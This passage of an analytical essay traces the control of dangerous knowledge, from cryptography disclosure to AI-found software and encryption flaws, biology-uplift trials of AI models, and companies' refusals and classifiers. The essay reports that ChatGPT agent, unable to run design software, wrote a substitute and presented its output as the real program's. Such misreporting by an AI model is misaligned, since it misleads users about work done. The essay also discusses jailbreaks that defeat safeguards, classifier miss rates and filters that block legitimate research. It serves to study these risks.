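In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and judges in California ruled that source code is a form of speech. By then, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and online shops could not work without it. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let American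 companies export most encryption products after a technical review.

### Who was right?

The government had serious reasons for concern. According to Wallerstein, officials feared that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA could hardly break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, and learn things that would help them attack American ones. A badly timed paper could also have shortened the life of a great deal of equipment, because code machines stay in service for decades. In 1982 some American machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last through 2030.

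Part of this came true, since any government or criminal can now use encryption that is extremely hard to break. The public record does not show how much intelligence the NSA lost as a result. But web browsing, private messages and online banking also rely on the methods that academics published. Wallerstein saw in 1982 that businesses would need strong encryption to protect their data from foreign tampering, and that too much secrecy could therefore harm national security.

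Of the four conditions for control, the second and fourth look weakest. Others were going to find the ideas, and some already had. In 1997 Britain disclosed that mathematicians at its codebreaking agency had secretly discovered the main principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Effective control would also have left ordinary commerce unprotected.

However, the episode is weaker evidence against controlling dangerous knowledge in general, because most of the disputed work concerned making codes. Better codes mainly protect the people who use them, and the NSA objected because part of its job was breaking other people's codes. Knowledge of how to break a system that millions of people already use is a harder case.

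### Notice, repair, publication

When somebody finds a flaw that would let an intruder into a computer, programmers disagree about whether to publish it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the two original positions. Supporters of "no disclosure" think that publishing a flaw gives attackers instructions. Supporters of "full disclosure" answer that users can protect themselves only from dangers they know about, and that publicity makes companies fix their products.

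The field settled on a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the maker about the flaw privately, the maker prepares a repair, called a patch, and the finder then publishes. Many finders set a deadline and publish then even if the patch is not ready, because a maker who expects the flaw to stay secret has little reason to spend money on fixing it. Google's Project Zero and a centre at Carnegie Mellon University work this way, and an international standard describes a version of the practice. Unlike Restricted Data, which stays secret until an official releases it, a software flaw is supposed to stay secret only until people can protect themselves.

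### When publication helps the defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether AI researchers could borrow this practice. It compares what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or if they cannot use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The trained virologist who could have used the bird flu papers is an example.

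How much defenders gain depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread. With software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Flaws are also so common that attackers can usually find some themselves.

Disclosure helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters. Knowledge of a virus may not bring protection either, since some viruses still have no vaccine. With AI, the weak point may be a useful social habit, such as trusting a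 familiar voice. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and that trust cannot be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively expect publication to harm security on balance more often in AI than in software, though they do not count the other benefits of open science.

They also reject Joliot's 1939 excuse that somebody else would soon publish anyway. They say a researcher should instead ask what decision he or she would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is good advice for people writing a field's rules, but it is less helpful to a single laboratory in Joliot's position.

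### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind perhaps 70 percent of websites. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found two critical flaws in it with the help of AI models. They told PHP's maintainers privately, but word got out early, and on 21 October the maintainers released emergency patches. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that such shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had broken in. By 26 October attackers had got into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK (October 2026).

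This seems to support Shevlane and Dafoe. A fix was available almost as soon as the public heard of the danger, and operators could install it immediately. Most of the visible harm from the early leak came from sites having to close while operators installed the fix.

Less reassuringly, Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the issue for two years before it became public. Even a patch that takes only weeks to write protects nobody until someone writes it, and deadlines are meant to prevent such delays. According to Ferreira's headline, the attack was also ravaging servers by early November, so the calm reports of October may have been premature, although a headline doesn't establish how many victims there were.

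AI puts more strain on the repair stage. Sandle (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. AI helped the researchers turn the PHP flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the patches. Popular AI warns that it may also make unpatched servers easier to target. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but it is hard to confirm because attackers who had found them would have kept quiet.

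In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser thought a PHP flaw was so serious that he described it without releasing his attack program. Two companies then built their own, according to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026). Withholding the program still stopped people who lacked the skill to write one. An AI model that supplies that skill removes much of this protection, which is one reason AI companies have held back some models with strong hacking abilities.

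### A secret that lasted two months

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, a widely used family of codes, with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. No such machine exists yet. Google consulted the US government and kept its designs secret. It instead published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets outsiders verify mathematically that a design exists without seeing it. Babbush and Neven urged other teams to do the same.

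Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better result, when it did not. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited bugs in Google's checking software. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood, but outsiders had learned that a result is harder to trust when its details are hidden.

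Then, on 1 June, a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published designs about as efficient as Google's. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Schrottenloher had read the Google group's earlier papers and worked out how to do it. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and he concluded that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. In Bostrom's terms, Google had contained the data hazard but created an idea hazard and an attention hazard.

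This is one experiment in a small field, and the clues were already in print. Still, such a clear measurement of how long a secret lasts is unusual, and two months is much shorter than the years companies need to change their encryption.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (statement quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they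 made the discoveries. The technical chief of Britain's cyber agency called the discovery new and valid but also saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On Shevlane and Dafoe's test, withholding is easier to defend here than it would have been for PHP. The remedy is to move to *post-quantum* codes, which rest on different mathematics, but this is more like replacing master-key locks than installing a patch. Both companies plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Old messages will remain at risk even after the move, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

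But officials could not warn people without giving them a clue to which codes were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, who concluded within a day from the warning's wording and recommendations that they were probably elliptic curve codes. On 7 December *The New York Times* reported the same thing. Its sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

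"Replicate" and "separately found" may describe different events. If OpenAI had no idea that a weakness existed, two laboratories discovered it independently within months of each other, and a third could do the same. If OpenAI had heard a rumour, a hint was enough for a capable team to find the weakness, and every capable team now has that hint. In either case the method seems unlikely to stay secret for long, so the value of withholding it depends on how many systems change their codes in the meantime.

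Secrecy also caused confusion. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who know the facts have, as he understands it, promised to keep them secret, and that the agency responsible for civilian standards named no algorithms. The public was left to guess, and many people confused the withheld findings with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about a different kind of cryptography, which posed no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that social media users were falsely claiming that someone had broken RSA even before those papers appeared. Openness had worked well earlier in the year for a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and later published the full attack, a much easier decision for a proposal than for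 codes that protect the internet.

The old argument over restricting research has also returned. Earlier reports claimed that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, writes that the agency did not say whether it had. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also have a reason to refuse that Rivest and Adleman lacked. They test how well their models break codes to learn what the models can do before releasing them, and a company that stopped testing might unknowingly sell that ability to everyone.

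## Experiments on whether AI models help people do biology that could be misused

Since 2024, researchers have measured how much AI models help people do biology, known as "uplift", by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Recent models help a great deal with answering questions and writing plans. But people still have to carry out good advice in a laboratory, where the measured benefit has been small and uncertain. However, the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a later analysis found that those models often gave bad advice.

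### The studies of 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 12 teams of three people, ranging from novices to experts, to act as attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two chatbots. Experts then scored each plan on whether the biology would work and whether a group could carry out the operation. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was *statistically significant*, meaning that chance could plausibly explain both. Even the teams with chatbots wrote plans with flaws that made success extremely unlikely.

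Twelve teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The teams used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some requests, so the study partly measured how well people could get around the refusals.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI supplied a research version of its GPT-4 model with weaker safeguards. Graders marked the participants' written answers out of ten. With the model, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, while completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, because they were small, scores varied widely, and there were only a hundred participants.

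In both studies, any help the models gave was too small for a study of that size to detect, which doesn't show that they gave none. The studies also tested models that are now long out of date. In OpenAI's study, the experts seemed to gain more than the students, the opposite of what people who worry mainly about novices might expect.

### Large gains on paper

By early 2025, AI models had begun to outscore specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether people without that expertise could use the models' answers.

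Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI models help novices, using 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the sets without AI, and the novices with models outperformed them on three of those four.

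The whole interval is far above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain. But the ratio doesn't show how accurate the novices became, since a fourfold rise could be from 5 to 20 percent or from 20 to 80. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

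Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices evidently failed to ask for the best answer, or did not recognise it when they got it. This limits how much an unskilled person can get from a model today, but people could close much of the gap by learning to use models better, without learning more biology.

Anthropic ran a harder exercise in 2026, giving biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. The twelve who used a version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model without its usual safeguards earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for people with only the internet.

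The graders also looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of them on average, and those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Even the best procedures contained two, so nobody wrote one that would have worked. Having fewer errors matters mainly to someone who can find and fix those that remain.

Small differences between models in this exercise mean little. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made 5.6 critical errors, fewer than another group later made with its successor, but the earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect written procedure would leave a major obstacle, because experts find the laboratory work difficult too.

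### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest test of that gap in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned them at random to two groups and gave each person 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

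*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with five tasks. Three "core" tasks together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the participants made a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which supplies they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

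The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
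| Core task: routine handling | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: choices on a computer, then bench work | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: making a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task: measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in routine handling, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out.

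Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got before they stopped. At 21 of 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had succeeded. These results are not independent, because a few people who start well can count as successes at one step after another and raise their group's figures throughout. A statistical analysis of people's progress put the probability that the models helped at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

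### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished all the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to finish. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore can't rule out a doubling.

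Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, and the analysis gives about an 86 percent probability that they helped. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely, and the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks is well outside the interval.

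Individual ability seems to have mattered more than the models. If success at one of the two harder core tasks had been independent of success at the other, about four of the 153 participants would have completed everything, based on the overall success rates, but nine did. Part of the difference comes from people who dropped out and so failed every task. The rest suggests that a few participants were good at all the tasks, whichever group they were in.

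Five people in the internet group, all with hardly any laboratory experience, completed all three tasks in eight weeks using only public information. A lack of information or training therefore did not stop a few capable novices from completing these tasks. But Active Site had provided the laboratory and supplies, had simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore did not test how hard it would be for an attacker to get materials or set up a laboratory.

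Most experts had expected the models to help more. In a separate survey, biologists and people with a strong record in forecasting predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models would finish. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They apparently think that much of the risk comes from people who don't need a model's help, or that other obstacles would hold many novices back.

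### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory seemed more favourable to the models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory a common three-day task with harmless materials. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

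With such small groups, this is weak evidence. If the model had no effect, the four successes would still split at least this far in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The results after a second attempt are unclear. Four people with the model had succeeded by then. The paper reports that three of the five people without it had also succeeded, but it describes only two successes in that group, one on each attempt.

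The pilot was more useful for showing how the models' advice fails. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided that mistake, but its answers were often so long and detailed that they slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should record how a model helps or misleads people rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Careful observation is worthwhile, but it cannot show whether three successes came from the model or from three capable people. The Active Site trial faced the same problem of variation and reduced it by recruiting fifteen times as many participants.

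### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory, and the histories of past weapons programmes also suggest that it is hard to acquire. The responses of Active Site's participants fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Participants with access to models lost confidence in them over the weeks, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

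A second analysis of the trial complicates this explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The paper concentrates on the core task that began on a computer, where participants had to work out a plan from a set of options before starting at the bench. A model ought to be good at this sort of problem, since it takes no manual skill.

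Sixty of the 77 people with models requested supplies. According to their notebooks, 27 of them used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right combination but used the wrong method. That left 29 with a workable plan, of whom 12, or 41 percent, succeeded. The original study had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, even though many had requested several options at once, only some of which were right. This made it look as though 44 people had a correct plan and then failed in the lab.

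On the original count, only 21 percent of the people with a correct plan succeeded at the bench. The new count nearly doubles that figure. Slightly more than half of the 60 people failed to settle on a workable plan, and slightly more than half of those who had one then failed at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a good plan may also have been better at the bench.

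This distinction matters for predicting the effects of newer models, because a better model doesn't remove a lack of manual skill, but developers can correct wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that the older models also handled badly written questions much less well. Novices write many such questions. A new trial might therefore find more uplift even if its participants were no more skilled.

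The analysis shows that the trial's low success rates are a poor measure of how much manual skill novices lack. It does not rule out lack of skill as an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. It also does not show that the models made planning worse. The internet group completed this task about as often, so its members may have made as many planning mistakes, and a wrong choice in a notebook could be the participant's fault rather than the model's.

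In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly that people overestimate this kind of skill. They separate basic laboratory technique, which they think a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They point out that high-school students and amateurs learn basic laboratory skills all the time. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

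The Active Site trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group succeeded at routine handling, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But success rates for the harder tasks were much lower, and basic technique may not explain all of the difference. Most students also learn among teachers and classmates who can see their mistakes. A person working in secret would not have this help, though a model that could watch and correct a beginner might one day replace some of it.

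### How reassuring are the results?

People who find the evidence reassuring can point out that neither bench trial has shown a significant improvement in how many people finish, and that even trained biologists with a 2026 model could not write a complete working procedure. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If people who already know the techniques get little practical help, novices are unlikely to get much more.

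The main reply is that the bench trial measured old models used by people who were still learning to use them. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Participants earned an hourly wage and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would have stronger motives and more time, and could consult other people. METR's post warns that trials like this one may understate what models can do in real use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable.

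Hong and colleagues' combined analysis suggests that models made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, though this estimate is as uncertain as the one for a typical task. In absolute terms, if the estimate is right, about nine novices in a hundred would finish with a model, compared with seven without one. That is a small change for society if hardly any novices want to do harm and all of them still need a laboratory. But the same trial with a newer model might give a very different figure, which can't be predicted from the 2025 result.

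Both sides also have to infer the risk of an actual attack from test results. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far evaluations of AI models are from estimating that risk. A written test leaves out laboratory work, and a bench trial that provides free supplies leaves out how people would get them. Neither measures how many people would attempt an attack.

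### Exercises with models from 2026

The published trials with 2026 models all appear to have been done on paper, without laboratory work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported one such exercise with its Claude Mythos 5 model, in which six biologists with doctorates planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each worked for 16 hours with a partner who was expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, including two of the world's leading experts, and the other three were generalists.

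Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic concludes that access to the model seems to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. If the specialists were better, this result would be less likely but still possible. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. The exercise is a reason to run a larger trial, and it suggests that a general biologist may now be able to do some work that used to require a specialist.

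In another exercise, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological attacks. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers complained that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it recovered badly when someone pointed out its mistakes.

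Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to produce known biological weapons. The company thinks the model cannot replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop new ones, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it is assessing its own product, and these exercises used only a handful of people.

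Nobody seems to have published a bench trial of novices with models this recent. Such trials are slow. METR's post reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and that AI companies released four new leading models during it. The author proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker written tests that companies give every new model.

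### Do experts matter more than novices?

Most of these studies test whether a model can help someone who knows almost nothing, which may be the wrong group to focus on. An expert can tell when an answer is wrong, ask a better question and repair a flawed plan, so a model that makes four critical errors may be useful to an expert long before it is useful to a beginner. If so, a government that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would be slow to notice that models were already helping experts.

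Experts also start closer to success than beginners do. A model that explained bacteria to Seiichi Endo, the virologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, might have helped more than one that taught a beginner the basics. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields.

The case for watching novices is that far more people lack biological training than have it, so most of the few who want to commit mass murder will be novices. How much a model adds to the danger from each group depends on how many would-be attackers the group contains, how likely each is to succeed, and how much the model raises that likelihood. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 would-be attackers are novices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and two are experts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of successful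 attacks is 0.001 from the novices and 0.002 from the experts. A model that doubled the experts' chances would add 0.002 expected attacks. It would have to triple the novices' chances to add as many.

If there were ten thousand novices instead, they would be the larger danger. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't conclude that experts always matter more. But a modest uplift to a few capable people can matter as much as a large uplift to many incapable ones. Sandberg and Nelson's model of an attack leads to a similar conclusion.

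The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' scores rose more than the students'. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that the model was more useful to people who knew more. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people struggle to notice a model's errors in a field they do not know, so they may feel it helped them a great deal when some of that help was wrong.

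The people of most concern may be those with a few years of training and one or two gaps in their knowledge, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They could gain the most from a model, since a leading specialist may not need one and a complete beginner may be unable to use one. None of the published bench trials appears to have tested such people.

METR's post calls for pilot studies with experts to begin now, and explains why they will be harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, researchers must decide what counts as success when the work is new, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision. Experts also vary far more than novices do, so a trial comparing two groups might need a large number of them. Researchers could instead have each expert do similar tasks with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices.

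## What AI companies stop their models from saying

AI companies began restricting their models before laboratory trials had settled how much the models help people make weapons. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each activated stronger protections for a new model while admitting that they could not show it needed them. The protections have since become broader, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how much legitimate work they block.

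Much of what the companies withhold is already published, so a filter on a model can do little to keep it secret. The case for filters depends on what a model adds to the published facts.

### How an answer differs from a library book

A book gives every reader the same text, and the reader has to find it, decide whether to trust it and work out how it applies. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model could sort the reliable information from the rest and answer questions as they come up. It might also pass on know-how that is otherwise tacit.

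ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can search the web and use other software by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of a version that did not refuse requests. SecureBio gave this version ten very hard biology questions whose answers were in one obscure publication or scattered across several, and the model got four right. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favored the newer model in the comparison. But seven outside experts who each spent a few hours with the newer model had a similar impression, and thought it could do days of research in minutes. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a partly trained person's work and thousands of dollars. In another test, the model could not run a piece of design software, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output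 as the real program's.

An answer assembled from public facts can still be what Bostrom calls a data hazard, because it saves the reader work, as the bibliography of the Livermore bomb experiment would have. An answer can also be what he calls an attention hazard if the model picks out the most promising of many published approaches. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did this better than earlier models.

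Correcting a user's mistakes fits the typology less neatly. When a model explains why a user's experiment failed, the explanation may not be printed anywhere, and it is more like teaching than publication. The second of the four conditions for control, that the information is not already available, therefore has to apply to the help as well as to the facts. Facts in every textbook are already available, but a diagnosis of one person's failed experiment may not be, at least to someone who has no expert to ask.

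### Refusals, classifiers and bans

Companies train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others only in general terms. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that ordinary users would get high-level explanations of sensitive biology, but not the step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

Training does not always work, so companies add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. ChatGPT agent had a fast classifier that picked out anything about biology and a slower one that sorted that material into categories. OpenAI intended to give no one help with making a weapon. It withheld detailed help with engineering or growing organisms from the public but planned to offer it to vetted scientists. Anyone could get general explanations.

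In addition to the classifiers, the company uses software and human reviewers to look for users who seem to be planning harm. It can ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official said that the company needed "near perfection", with people ready to catch whatever the automated systems missed.

The figures OpenAI published a month later fall short of that. When specialists with doctorates tried to get forbidden answers out of ChatGPT agent, its training alone produced a safe response 88 percent of the time. On a separate set of difficult cases, the slower classifier caught 84 percent of the items it should have flagged, and about 35 percent of the items it did flag were acceptable. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to misses. These tests were much harder than ordinary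 traffic, and some of the examples were ones an earlier version of the classifier had gotten wrong.

OpenAI expects that a would-be attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. The classifier's misses are not random, since a trick that works once may well work again. If they were random, someone who needed only three forbidden answers would get all three past it about four times in a thousand. Both companies therefore concentrate on finding and fixing "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards consistently across many questions.

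### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic was the first to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under what it calls the AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model. It announced at the same time that it was releasing a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, weaker standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun preparing the measures before it had a model that might require them.

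In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new standard, and that it might relax the protections if further tests showed that it did not. The protections covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop a model from guiding someone through a long series of steps when that help added to what was possible without the model. They were not meant to hide single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent.

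OpenAI similarly chose in July to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company defines this as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, and it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. On questions about know-how usually learned at the bench, all the models OpenAI tested outscored 80% of biologists with doctorates, but none scored as well as the experts' consensus answers. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, they all scored below the median expert. Outside specialists saw no significant help with designing new threats.

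OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one of them looking important. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that this changed the company's case for releasing a model. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but from July 2025 its argument depended on the safeguards working. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same precautionary reason for protecting that model.

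Both decisions resemble Judge Warren's comparison of two mistakes in the *Progressive* case. Blocking too much is a nuisance that a company can correct, but blocking too little might contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. The companies had a better excuse than Warren for not estimating how likely the danger was, since the trials that might have supplied estimates had hardly begun. They also proposed to withhold much less. But their argument has the same weakness as his, because a company can use the argument to justify an ever wider filter if it never has to show that a danger is likely.

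### Wider limits in 2026

The filters became wider. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It thought those models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. It could no longer say this of its current models, so it launched the most recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with limits on "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries".

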